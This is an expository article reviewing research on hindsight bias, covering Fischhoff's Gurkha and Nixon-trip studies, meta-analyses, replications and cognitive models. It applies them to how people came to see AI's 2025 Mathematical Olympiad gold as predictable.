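# Hindsight bias and the retrospective obviousness of AI advances

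## What hindsight bias is and how it is measured

Hindsight bias is people's tendency to judge an event more predictable once they know it happened than they did, or would have, beforehand. Psychologists have studied it in experiments since the 1970s. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the field, reports that the bias had featured in more than 800 scholarly papers and cites examples from medical diagnosis, labour disputes, business start-ups and sport.

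One reaction to a recent AI result may be an example of hindsight bias. In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and scored just enough for a gold medal. Few people had forecast such a result for that year, but one reader in the online discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* called it "the performance I would have expected" from training bigger models harder.

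Perhaps that reader did expect it. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) made a serious case that the medal was unremarkable, arguing that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than problems AI systems could already solve. But nobody could know before the contest how hard that year's problems would be. And a remark made after the event can't establish what someone thought before it, because a person who expected the medal and a person who has forgotten being surprised would write the same sentence. Psychologists address this problem by controlling who knows the outcome and when.

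### The three parts of the bias

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three parts. Memory distortion is misremembering one's earlier prediction as closer to the outcome than it was ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the sense that the outcome was bound to happen, given the state of the world ("It had to happen"). Foreseeability is the belief that one personally could have seen the outcome coming ("I knew it would happen"). Their example is a voter who in August 2008 gives Barack Obama a 60% chance of winning the presidency and, after he wins, decides that the chance in August was at least 80%.

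Roese and Vohs picture these parts as levels, with memory at the bottom and foreseeability at the top, and suppose that a belief at one level can contribute to the one below it. For example, someone who is sure he knew Obama would win has some reason to think the victory was inevitable. They admit that there is little evidence for this arrangement. The parts can also change in opposite directions. In the experiment in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' recollections of what they had expected moved towards the outcome by 7.2 points on average, while their ratings of its foreseeability fell by 12.6 points and of its inevitability by 8.5. A person may therefore say that some advance had to come without misremembering what they predicted, or misremember it and still feel surprised.

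### Why learning from an outcome is not a bias

People should change their minds when they learn what happened. This is a common reply to research on hindsight bias, and Roese and Vohs accept it. They place the error in what people use the new knowledge for. A doctor who sees a tumour on today's X-ray should use that image to treat the patient. But if the doctor testifies that a colleague should have spotted the tumour on an earlier X-ray, one that looks fine to the unaided eye, the doctor is judging the colleague by information that did not exist when the colleague read it.

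Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give an example simple enough to calculate. Someone draws balls from an urn that holds red and blue balls in an unknown proportion, replacing each ball after drawing it. The first four draws produce two reds and two blues, so the best estimate of the chance of blue on the fifth draw is 50%. The fifth ball is blue, which raises the estimate for the next draw. If every proportion seemed equally likely at the start, the standard rule for updating gives (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 57%. Raising the estimate is correct, but it would be a mistake to claim to have thought 57% before the fifth draw.

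Wars and elections don't have known probabilities, as draws from an urn do. Nobody can calculate how far the outcome of one should shift a sensible person's view, so it is hard to show that any particular shift is too large. Experimenters therefore test whether people can report what they thought before learning the outcome, or what they would have thought without knowing it.

### The memory design and the hypothetical design

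In a memory design, researchers record a person's prediction, reveal the outcome and then ask the person to recall the prediction. For example, a football fan gives the home team a 50% chance before the match, the team wins, and a week later the fan remembers having said 65%. The 15-point gap measures the bias. Because the original prediction is on record, this design can show that an individual made an error. But it can't be used without a recorded prediction, and a person who remembers the number correctly will show no bias, however inevitable the result now seems to them.

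In a hypothetical design, one group learns the outcome and answers as if it did not know it, while the other group never learns it. Suppose both groups watch the match but only one sees the ending, in which the home team wins. If the fans who saw the ending can set that knowledge aside, their average estimate of the home team's chances should match the other group's. Researchers can use this design for events that nobody made predictions about, such as old wars. However, it cannot show that any one person is biased. A fan in the informed group who says 65% might have said 65% without knowing the result, so the bias is visible only in the difference between the averages.

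### Fischhoff's Gurkha experiment

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in November 1814. The passage included evidence favoring each side. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they were brave fighters on ground that suited their raiding tactics. The older British commanders knew only war on the plains, their troops suffered from heat and cold, and their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

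Fischhoff assigned the students at random to five groups. One group read the passage alone. The other four each read the passage with an added sentence that presented a different ending as true, so three of these four groups received a false ending. All the students then estimated how probable each of the four endings had been, given the passage. The averages for one set of 100 students, 20 to a group, were as follows.

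| Ending the group read | British victory | Gurkha victory | Stalemate, no peace settlement | Stalemate with a peace settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8% | 21.3% | 32.3% | 12.3% |
| British victory (true) | 57.2% | 14.3% | 15.3% | 13.4% |
| Gurkha victory | 30.3% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 25.7% | 17.0% | 48.0% | 9.9% |
| Stalemate with settlement | 33.0% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 27.0% |

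Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while students who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Each false outcome was also rated more probable by the students who believed it had happened. The same passage could be interpreted to support any of the four outcomes.

Fischhoff ran this procedure six times, on four events: the Gurkha campaign, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two cases from psychotherapy. Each run had four endings, which gave 24 comparisons. Reading an ending made it seem more probable in all 24, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the rises ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. The largest was for the British victory, so that example is a poor guide to the typical case. Fischhoff called the effect "creeping determinism". The word "creeping" matters because the students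 usually stopped short of certainty, and only 2.1% of those who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100%.

Less likely endings gained more when the gain is measured in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. For the British victory, reading the ending raised the odds from 33.8/66.2, or 0.51, to 57.2/42.8, or 1.34, a factor of about 2.6. In the run on Atlanta that Fischhoff reports in full, students who had not read the true ending gave it a probability of 11.2%, while those who had read it gave it 30.6%. That is a smaller gain in percentage points than for the British victory, but it multiplies the odds by 3.5, the largest ratio in the study. Across all 24 endings the average ratio was 1.96, and the ratio was higher for endings that the uninformed students had thought less likely.

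The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was. In another run of the Gurkha story, students who knew no ending gave the remark about officers learning caution 4.28 on a scale of one to seven, compared with 5.78 among those who had read of a British victory and 4.11 among those who had read of a Gurkha one. Knowing the outcome changed which facts seemed relevant. This was an early sign of the sense-making that psychologists now treat as one cause of the bias.

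In this first experiment, the students were free to use what they knew, so they may have learned something from the ending. To test this, Fischhoff gave the same stories with endings to 80 members of a statistics class and told them to answer as they would have "had you not known what happened". They could not do this, and in 13 of 16 comparisons their average estimate for the ending they had read was still higher than the average among students who had read no ending. The mean difference was 9.2 points, which was not significantly different from the 10.8 in the first experiment.

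The Gurkha story, which had produced the largest effect in the first experiment, produced almost none in this one. Students who tried to ignore the British victory put its probability at 29.8%, compared with 29.4% among the uninformed. For two of the three false Gurkha endings, the difference was in the opposite direction to hindsight bias. Fischhoff could find no explanation except sampling error, which is plausible with 15 to 20 people in a group. The best-known example in the literature is therefore strong evidence that outcomes change judgments, but only weak evidence that people cannot undo the change. The stronger evidence that they cannot comes from the Atlanta story and the therapy cases.

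In a third experiment, Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed that their peers had given that ending a higher probability in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 points on average. The bias therefore affects what people think others should have foreseen, as well as what they think they would have foreseen themselves, which is how it comes to affect blame.

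### Remembering the Nixon trips

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth studied real predictions in 1972, when President Nixon was about to visit China and then the Soviet Union. Their subjects, again students in Israel, gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the two superpowers agreeing on a joint space programme. After the trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to fill in the same questionnaire with their original numbers. If they had forgotten a number, they were to put the one they would have given at the time. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

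The table shows the share of students in each group whose memory errors leaned in the biased direction, which is upwards for events they thought had happened and downwards for events they thought had not.

| Trip | Predicted | Recalled | Students | Events believed to have happened | Events believed not to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 20 February | 5 March | 26 | 70.8% | 65.2% |
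| Soviet Union | 23 May | 6 June | 26 | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| China | 20 February | 11 June | 41 | 81.1% | 40.5% |
| Soviet Union | 20 February | 11 June | 41 (the same students) | 85.7% | 38.5% |
| Soviet Union | 20 February | about 15 October, by post | 23 | 85.0% | 71.4% |

If memory errors were random, about half the students would lean each way. For events they believed had happened, 67% leaned towards the outcome when they recalled their predictions after two weeks, and 84% did after a longer delay, which Fischhoff and Beyth describe as three to six months. The increase suggests that the bias may grow with time, perhaps because people reconstruct more as they remember less. But the difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and the students with long and short delays mostly came from different classes, so something other than delay could explain it.

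The bias was weaker for events that did not happen. The shares were 64% after the short delay and 51%, about chance, after the long one. Fischhoff and Beyth had not expected this. They suggested that people pay less attention to non-events than to events. They also suggested that these trips disappointed observers who had hoped for more, so some students may have accurately remembered the non-events as surprising.

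These percentages count people and don't measure how far each memory moved. To estimate that, we can use a line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers. On that line, students who had given an event 50% remembered giving it a little over 72% if they thought it had happened, and a little over 38% if they thought it had not. Ordinary forgetting pulls extreme answers towards the middle, but it would not move the same starting number in two directions.

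The students' remembered forecasts contained far fewer surprises than their original ones. The original forecasts were fairly accurate, except that the students were too sure of what would not happen. They later believed that 10% of the events they had given a 0% chance had occurred. But they believed that very few of the events they remembered rating below 30% had occurred.

Fischhoff and Beyth also asked 64 students who had never made a prediction what they *would* have said before the trips. The results were similar, with over 60% leaning towards the outcome. Making a forecast beforehand did little to protect people from hindsight bias when they had to recall the forecast from memory.

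### How large the effect is, and how reliable

Several hundred experiments have followed, and two reviews have pooled them. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of .17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely, which they called small. They estimated that the bias might change no one's decisions and would change those of at most 7 to 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what kind of outcome people learned.

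*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an effect of d = .39, with a 95% confidence interval from .36 to .42. The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. The other review's r of .17 corresponds to a d of about .35 when the groups are of equal size, so the two results are close. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of .39 means that a random person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a random person who does not about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if knowing the outcome made no difference.

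Both reviews found larger effects for "almanac" questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for other material, and Guilbault and colleagues compared these questions directly with real events and case histories. The effect for a war, an election or a new computer system is therefore probably smaller than the average. Such averages also depend on what journals chose to publish, since only 12 of the 95 studies in the 2004 review were unpublished.

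Direct replications of Fischhoff's work have given mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen, Kwan and colleagues used 890 participants to repeat his second experiment, in which people try to ignore the ending. The average effect was d = 0.60, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications. Chen and colleagues also used 608 participants to repeat a 1977 experiment in which people judge how likely a scientific result is to recur. The average effect was d = 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

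Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same second experiment with 431 Brazilians in a preregistered study and found no significant difference between people who knew an ending and people who did not. They also found no association between depressive symptoms and the strength of the bias. The register lists another failed replication from 2024, under the name Pinto, but that entry describes the same extension to depressive symptoms and reports the null result in nearly the same words. The two may well be one project, in which case the count is one success and one failure, not one success and two failures.

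The failed replication is hard to reconcile with the idea that hindsight bias produces an effect of 0.60 wherever someone reads a story with an ending. If the Brazilian participants were spread evenly over five conditions, as in Fischhoff's design, each condition had about 86 people, enough to detect an effect of that size nearly every time. But the failure does not show that the bias is absent. Seda and colleagues pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis and found a small effect in the usual direction, d = 0.12. The confidence interval in their abstract, 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly lopsided around 0.12 and may contain a misprint, but it lies above zero. The result also comes from a hypothetical design with old, neutral stories that did not concern the participants, and it does not affect the evidence from memory designs.

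*Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports an experiment in which 399 people stated how confident they were before a task and later tried to recall what they had said. Their memories had shifted towards how well they actually did (d = .36), an effect close to the average in the older reviews. The shift appeared in all four groups, whatever training they had received.

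In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff considers the bias well established across a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings, and adds that warning people about it has no discernible effect. Other longtime researchers are less sure how general it is. *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, by Blank, Bernstein and colleagues, tested the common belief among scientists that researchers who register their predictions before a study are less prone to feel afterwards that they knew the result all along. Among 351 people presenting posters at conferences, registration was unrelated to how expected the presenters said their results were (r = −.01). The presenters answered only after the fact, so the study cannot show whether they had really expected those results. But Blank and colleagues, whom Rubin quotes at length in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, also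 reviewed the older literature and concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is. The Brazilian result and the near-zero differences in Fischhoff's second test of the Gurkha story fit that view.

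## How a surprising result comes to feel expected

Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster called Joan put the chance of an AI reaching gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 5%. AI systems did reach that level in July 2025. A few months later, a colleague asks Joan what she had expected. She sincerely answers that she had put the chance at about 20%, and that the result was bound to come.

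Several processes could explain Joan's shift from 5% to 20%. Roese and Vohs list faulty memory, the search for an explanation, the ease of finding one, and motive. These can overlap, and Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias: On Being Wise After the Event*, concluded that no single theory explained all the findings.

### Rebuilding a forgotten estimate

If Joan remembers writing "5%", her memory isn't distorted. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) reports that most researchers agree the distortion occurs when people have forgotten their answer and try to reconstruct it. Learning the outcome also makes people more likely to forget their answer, but Roese and Vohs judge that this contributes less to the bias than the reconstruction does.

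Hindsight bias also depends on how firmly someone remembers the outcome. Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which hearing the correct answer three times produced more bias than hearing it once. In another, people showed less bias if they tried to recall their own answer a week after learning the correct one than if they tried immediately. That seems to conflict with the study of Nixon's trips, where the bias looked larger after several months. The likely reason is that people soon forget a trivia answer but remember that Nixon went to China. Joan would similarly remember a gold medal that colleagues keep mentioning, while her memory of her 5% faded.

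Anchoring is the simplest explanation of how people reconstruct an earlier guess. Someone guesses that the Eiffel Tower is 100 metres high and then learns that it is 324. When later asked to recall the guess, they start from 324, work back towards what they might have said, and stop too soon, perhaps at 200.

Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000) proposed a more detailed account, the RAFT model ("Reconstruction After Feedback with Take The Best"), in *Hindsight bias: a by-product of knowledge updating?* It describes how people choose between two options and later try to remember their choice. *Hindsight bias: How knowledge and heuristics affect our reconstruction of the past* (Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage, 2003) illustrates the model with a colleague, Peter, who bet that Al Gore would beat George W. Bush in 2000 and later remembered having picked Bush.

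In the model, Peter compares the candidates on a few cues, starting with the one he trusts most. He stops at the first cue that favours one man and picks that man. This shortcut is the "Take The Best" in the model's name.

| Cue, most trusted first | Gore | Bush, before the result | Bush, after the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises economic prosperity | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Has charisma | No | Unknown | Yes |
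| Is a president seeking re-election | No | No | No |
| Belongs to the party in office | Yes | No | No |

Before the election, only the last cue distinguished the candidates, and it favored Gore, so Peter bet on him. Peter hadn't known whether Bush had charisma, but after Bush won, he came to assume so because winners tend to have it. When he later forgot his bet and went through the cues again, he stopped at charisma and concluded that he must have picked Bush. The result had changed the information he used to reconstruct his bet, rather than his memory of the bet itself.

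Hoffrage and his co-authors tested this by recording what people knew as well as what they chose. After people learned the right answer, their knowledge of the cues shifted towards it more often than away from it. Among people who received no answer, shifts in the two directions were equally common. The model used this later knowledge to predict whether a recollection would be biased, accurate or reversed, and was correct in 83.5% of cases in one study and 69.5% in the other. They also reported in their 1999 working paper that helping people recall their old knowledge reduced the bias.

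If learning an outcome causes bias by filling gaps in people's knowledge, people with more gaps should show more bias. Hertwig and colleagues simulated people comparing the populations of German cities. Those who knew 30% of the relevant facts showed about seven times as much bias as those who knew 90%. False beliefs also reduced the bias, partly because the simulated people reached a deciding cue sooner, leaving fewer earlier cues where filling a gap could change the answer. The evidence from real people is much weaker. In one earlier experiment, those who knew more showed less bias, but the correlation was only −.15.

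RAFT covers choices between options, so applying it to Joan, who gave a probability, extends it. Suppose that in 2022 she knew that AI systems were poor at olympiad problems, but didn't know whether companies would spend heavily on the task or whether the spending would help. From the medal, she infers that they did and that it helped. When she tries to reconstruct her estimate, she uses these inferences as if she had known them in 2022, and gets a higher number.

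The SARA (Selective Activation and Reconstructive Anchoring) model, which Rüdiger Pohl and colleagues published in 2003, doesn't require Joan to learn any new fact. As Heydemann and Pohl describe it, people recall information from long-term memory into working memory item by item. To estimate how old Goethe was when he died, for example, someone might recall how long his contemporaries usually lived. Learning the true answer strengthens the links to memories that fit it. The answer can also prompt people to recall those memories first.

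On this account, Joan may have known in 2022 that AI systems failed at long proofs and that their scores on easier problems were rising. She recalled both facts when she settled on 5%. After the medal, she quickly recalls the rising scores but hardly recalls the failed proofs. Under SARA, her error therefore comes from drawing a lopsided sample from what she already knew, whereas under RAFT it comes from mistaking new knowledge for old.

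### Bias as a by-product of learning

Both models treat hindsight bias as a side effect of a useful process, which is combining new facts with existing knowledge. Someone who kept each new fact separate would remember their old estimates better but make worse new ones. Gross, Kreis and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge updating in real-world estimation*, tested whether hindsight bias and this kind of learning actually occur together.

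In one study, researchers asked people to estimate the populations of countries, showed them the true figures and then asked them to recall their first estimates. The recollections had moved towards the true figures, as is usual in hindsight bias. But people also made better estimates for countries whose figures they had not yet seen, so they had learned something general about how large countries are.

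In the second experiment, some participants saw the populations of other countries instead of the answers to their own questions, and their recollections still moved towards the truth. Another group saw the right numbers labelled as something unrelated, such as film budgets, and showed neither bias nor learning. Simple anchoring does not easily explain either result, because participants showed the bias without seeing the answers and did not show it when the right numbers carried no useful information.

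In *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) repeated the second experiment with 300 people and a more familiar subject, the sugar content of foods. This time the irrelevant numbers appeared as the longitudes of European cities, and the pattern was the same.

Updating is probably not the whole cause. If people recalled an estimate simply by making it again with better knowledge, their recollections should be as accurate as their new estimates, but in both studies they were less accurate. Kreis (2025), in *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation*, suggests that people also consider how accurate they are likely to have been. Some people may also simply have remembered their original number exactly, which would lower the average shift.

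The second experiment suggests that Joan's memory of her 2022 forecast could have started to change before the medal. Any news of machines doing well at mathematics would have taught her something about what they could do, and she might have read that back into her forecast. Country populations and sugar content are quantities, while her forecast concerned an event, but Kreis cites a 2019 study in which people also showed hindsight bias about events after revising their assumptions, without learning the outcome.

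### Finding a reason

Rebuilding can explain why Joan remembers 20%, but it doesn't fully explain her feeling that the medal *had* to happen. Roese and Vohs attribute that feeling mainly to sense-making, the search for a causal story, with a better story producing a greater bias.

Nestler, Blank and von Collani developed this idea into causal model theory in *Hindsight bias and causal attribution*. According to the theory, when an outcome conflicts with what someone expected, they look back for earlier events that might have caused it, giving weight to those that fit and neglecting those that don't. Whether or not these causal links are real, they make the outcome seem to follow from what came before, and so to have been more likely all along. Blank and Nestler compare the theory with RAFT and SARA, which deal mainly with memory, in *Cognitive process models of hindsight bias*.

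The search goes wrong partly because people look at the past differently from the future. Roese and Vohs take this point from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In 2022 Joan could see that a large increase in computing power might lead to a gold medal, a narrow failure or success at something else, and that a medal might come by several routes. In 2025 she starts from the medal, looks for its cause, finds the computing power and stops. She doesn't ask how often the same cause had failed to produce the same effect, which she would need to know to judge whether the medal was inevitable.

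Imagining how things might have gone differently does not always reduce hindsight bias. If Joan pictures the machines falling short, the medal will tend to seem less inevitable. But if she thinks "without all that computing power they would have failed", she has named a cause, and naming a satisfying cause increases the bias. Roese and Vohs give the example of an athlete who would have won "if she had trained harder". That thought makes her defeat easier to explain.

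Sense-making also seems to take effort. In an experiment that Bernstein and colleagues describe, people kept a number in mind while they learned an outcome and tried to recall their earlier judgment. Those with a two-digit number showed hindsight bias, and those with an eight-digit number did not. This counts against the idea Fischhoff favoured in 1975 that the mind absorbs outcomes automatically. But because people had to remember the number during both steps, we can't tell whether the effort goes into understanding the outcome or into rebuilding the old judgment.

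### How easily the reason comes

People also judge an explanation by how easily they think of it. In a series of studies that Roese and Vohs review, experimenters asked some people for two reasons why an event had turned out as it did, and others for ten. People asked for two showed more hindsight bias, although those asked for ten had been pushed to think of more causes. The second group apparently took the difficulty of finding ten reasons as a sign that the outcome had not been so predictable.

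When people had to explain how an event could have ended differently, finding two reasons reduced hindsight bias more than struggling to find ten. This difference disappeared when experimenters encouraged people to blame the difficulty on something arbitrary, such as the lighting in the room. That is good evidence that the bias depended on how easy it felt to find reasons, not on how good the reasons were. Bernstein and colleagues also cite a study in which hindsight bias was more frequent when questions appeared in colours that were easier to read.

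So Joan may feel surer she saw the medal coming if she has one short explanation than if she has studied the subject and can list a dozen partial ones. A phrase she has heard many times comes to mind almost effortlessly, whether or not it explains why the medal came in 2025 rather than 2035. Roese and Vohs link this effect of ease mainly to foreseeability.

### Wanting to have known

Motives also affect how foreseeable a result seems, and one of them is the wish for an orderly world. People find the idea that chance decides a great deal threatening, and those with a stronger need for control or for firm answers tend to show more hindsight bias. If Joan finds rapid change in AI unsettling, she may take some comfort in believing that it follows a course she can predict.

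Self-esteem has less consistent effects. Some studies find less bias after bad outcomes. When a company dismissed some workers, those who lost their jobs called the dismissals less foreseeable than their remaining colleagues or other local people did. In a stock-market game, the players who lost most were the least likely to say they could have foreseen the outcome. Other studies find more bias after bad outcomes. Israelis who had supported Benjamin Netanyahu in 1999 showed more hindsight bias about his defeat than those who had opposed him, perhaps because a loss hurts less if nothing could have prevented it.

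Roese and Vohs discuss two ways to reconcile these findings. One is that a bad outcome can seem both more inevitable and less foreseeable ("it had to happen, but nobody could have known"). The other is that the effect depends on who was responsible. People who had some control over a bad result protect themselves by saying they could not have foreseen it, whereas bystanders can only gain by saying they foresaw it.

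Joan built no system and staked no money, so she loses nothing by claiming she foresaw the result. A researcher who spent ten years on a rival method and told students the winning one would fail has a reason to call the medal unforeseeable. But he might also decide that he had ignored plain evidence. Bernstein and colleagues describe a theory by Mark Pezzo and Stephanie Pezzo in which people whose own mistake is too obvious to deny accept it and show strong hindsight bias, though they may not admit this in public. People's public statements about a result that embarrasses them are therefore poor evidence of what they believe.

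### When the result is astonishing

Joan found an explanation for the result that surprised her, but some results are so surprising that people can't explain them at first. The bias may then disappear or reverse. The marketing researchers Chezy Ofir and David Mazursky found that after a strong surprise, people may think "I could never have expected that" and judge the outcome less predictable than people who never learned it do.

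In a car-crash experiment by Calvillo and Gomes, hindsight bias varied with how surprising the crash was. As Bernstein and colleagues describe it, people watched traffic animations and stopped each one as soon as they were certain that a crash was coming. They then watched again, knowing the ending, and said when a first-time viewer would stop it. A separate group rated how surprising each crash was. There was no hindsight bias for unsurprising crashes. People thought that a first-time viewer would see moderately surprising crashes coming sooner than they had themselves, and very surprising ones later.

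In 2003, Pezzo proposed that a surprising result comes to feel expected when people manage to explain it. The model separates initial surprise, which people feel when an outcome conflicts with their expectations, from resultant surprise, which remains after they have tried to explain it. An outcome that causes no initial surprise needs no explanation and leaves little room for hindsight bias. People try to make sense of a surprising outcome, and they show the full bias if their explanation removes the surprise. If they can't explain it, they show little bias or see the outcome as less predictable than it seemed beforehand.

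An experiment by Yopchick and Kim fits this model. They described a fictional battle and told some participants who had won. When participants also learned that the winners had better discipline, they thought an uninformed person would have expected that victory. An irrelevant detail, such as which side had marched west, produced no bias. When the losers had better discipline, participants thought an uninformed person would have expected the losers to win. The SARA model can explain this reversal too, since a fact that favours the losers brings other such facts to mind. The experiment shows that the available facts affect the bias, but not that a feeling of surprise causes it.

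Fischhoff's first experiments seem to show the opposite, because the odds rose by the largest factor for the endings that uninformed students had thought least likely. Part of that pattern could be an artefact, because if a small group happens to give an ending an unusually low estimate, dividing by that estimate produces a large ratio. The endings were also merely unlikely, and his passages contained material that could support any of them, so students could explain an unexpected ending at once. Pezzo also predicts a strong bias in that case.

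Fischhoff's figures also give a rough idea of how far Joan's estimate might move. Her 5% is odds of 0.053. Multiplying those odds by his average factor of 1.96 would raise her estimate to about 9%, and multiplying them by his largest, 3.5, would raise it to about 16%. Even 16% is below her 20%, and far from having expected the medal. A reversal would be harder to see in her estimate, which can fall by only five points, and would show more clearly in what she says about whether anyone could have known.

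Applied to an AI result that astonishes people, the accounts give different predictions.

| Account | Before anyone has a simple explanation | Once a simple explanation is familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Fischhoff: the mind absorbs outcomes automatically | The result seems more predictable as soon as people hear of it, with the largest change in odds for the least likely results | Little further change, since the bias did not need an explanation |
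| Ofir and Mazursky: strong surprise can reverse the bias | People say that they could never have expected it | The reversal fades if the explanation removes the surprise |
| Pezzo: the bias depends on whether sense-making succeeds | Little bias, or a reversal | Full bias, even among people who were astonished at first |

Pezzo's model is the only one in which the explanation itself turns surprise into a sense that the result was expected. It implies that Joan could say "I can't believe it" in July and "it was bound to happen" in December, without any new evidence about how likely the medal had been in 2022. To test this, researchers would have to question the same people at both times and measure their surprise separately from their bias. Otherwise they could explain any result afterwards by assuming that sense-making succeeded where they found bias and failed where they did not.

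Readers may also find an explanation very quickly. The reader who claimed to have expected the olympiad result could already attribute it to companies training bigger models harder. For such a reader, Fischhoff's and Pezzo's accounts predict the same thing from the first day. Their predictions would differ only for a result that puzzled even people who follow AI closely.

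## Hindsight bias among experts, the public and encyclopedia writers

Most of the experiments described so far tested students and other volunteers on trivia, short stories and old wars. By contrast, some of the people who argue about AI progress are experts with reputations at stake, many lived through the events they describe, and nearly all rely partly on accounts written afterwards.

### Experts who had recorded their forecasts

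The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected numerical forecasts from political experts for almost twenty years. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. According to *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, each expert divided ten points among the three outcomes based on how likely each seemed.

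Tetlock also questioned experts again once the outcomes were known. They routinely remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events that later happened, according to *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's review of the book for The New Yorker. This was the same memory test as in the Nixon study, but with professionals and events in their own field.

*Experts Reluctant to Admit They Were Wrong*, a short item on Tetlock's research, reports that experts whose forecasts had failed completely mostly shrugged off the error and claimed to have been "almost" right. That defence runs counter to hindsight bias, because anyone who insists that the Soviet Union nearly survived is denying that its collapse was inevitable. But the same expert could also show the bias, by remembering that she gave the collapse a 40% chance when the record shows 20%, while calling the collapse a fluke.

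Richards Heuer of the CIA tried a similar test on intelligence analysts and described it in a chapter on hindsight published by the CIA (1999). He needed numerical forecasts of events whose outcomes nobody could dispute, which the agency's estimates seldom offered. He found several analysts who had made such forecasts on two subjects, and he thought their recollections tended to support the student experiments. But he admitted that the results were "not clear-cut", so they add little to Tetlock's.

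Psychologists disagree about whether expertise protects people from hindsight bias. Heuer reported that experts in similar tests had shown the same pattern as students, and he expected professionals to be more biased because their careers depend on seeming accurate. Roese and Vohs also cite research that found the bias in auditing and management. The RAFT model, however, implies that experts should show less bias because they have fewer gaps in their knowledge for an outcome to fill, though the evidence from real people is weak.

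Experts show hindsight bias too, but the evidence doesn't settle whether they are more or less prone to it than other people. An AI researcher in 2022 knew better than most people why olympiad problems were hard for machines, which should have made her less prone to the bias when an AI system later reached medal standard. But she could also explain that result sooner, which may have made it seem more predictable.

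Heuer also concluded that officials underestimate how much they learn from intelligence reports. He described an experiment in which people saw 25 factual questions with the correct answers marked, and said how they would have answered without that help. They overrated their chances of choosing correctly on 19 of the 25 questions in one run and on 20 in another. Someone who reads a report on a new AI system could make the same mistake and think they learned little from it.

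### The public during the pandemic

Giroux, Derksen and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19*, studied hindsight bias about an event that affected everyone and was still going on. Between June and September 2020, they asked people in Canada and the United States to estimate how many COVID-19 cases and deaths six countries would record. Eight to ten weeks later, they gave participants the current counts and asked them to recall their estimates. Of the 444 people they invited back, 212 took part, and they analysed the answers of 175.

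The original estimates missed the true figures by 0.46 standard deviations on average, while the recalled estimates missed by 0.21. The average change was 0.60 times the spread of individual changes, a bigger effect than in most laboratory studies.

The second experiment used a hypothetical design with 754 people. The uninformed group had answered in the summer. That autumn, new participants saw the counts and answered as they thought a peer of the same age and intelligence would have two months earlier. Their answers were closer to the truth than the uninformed group's (d = 0.47).

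Giroux and colleagues also asked how foreseeable and how inevitable the pandemic had been. Those ratings ran from −3.5 to +3.5, with negative numbers meaning unforeseeable or avoidable.

| Measure | Experiment 1, summer | Experiment 1, 8–10 weeks later | Experiment 2, uninformed group | Experiment 2, informed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from true counts, in standard deviations | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
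| Foreseeability | −1.21 | −1.04 | −1.12 | −1.17 |
| Inevitability, Canadians | −0.04 | −0.24 | −0.01 | −0.19 |
| Inevitability, Americans | −1.17 | −1.30 | −0.92 | −0.24 |

Participants thought the pandemic had been hard to foresee whenever they answered. Foreseeability ratings rose slightly in the first experiment but not in the second. The rise may be ordinary learning, because participants in the first experiment gave their current opinion rather than trying to recall an old one. Inevitability ratings rose only among Americans in the second experiment (d = 0.44). *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* had likewise found bias in memory but not in ratings of foreseeability or inevitability.

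A programming error weakens the memory result. Giroux and colleagues had planned to reveal the outcomes for only half the questions, so that the other half would show how far recollections drift anyway, but the error revealed them all. Someone who had guessed an absurdly high number and forgotten it would probably recall something more ordinary, and so closer to the truth, even without seeing the answer. Giroux and colleagues reply that earlier studies rarely found a shift on questions whose answers were not revealed. The second experiment avoids the problem because nobody had to remember anything, but its two groups answered at different stages of the pandemic. In both experiments, everyone first rated foreseeability and inevitability after the pandemic had begun, so those ratings could not be compared with true foresight.

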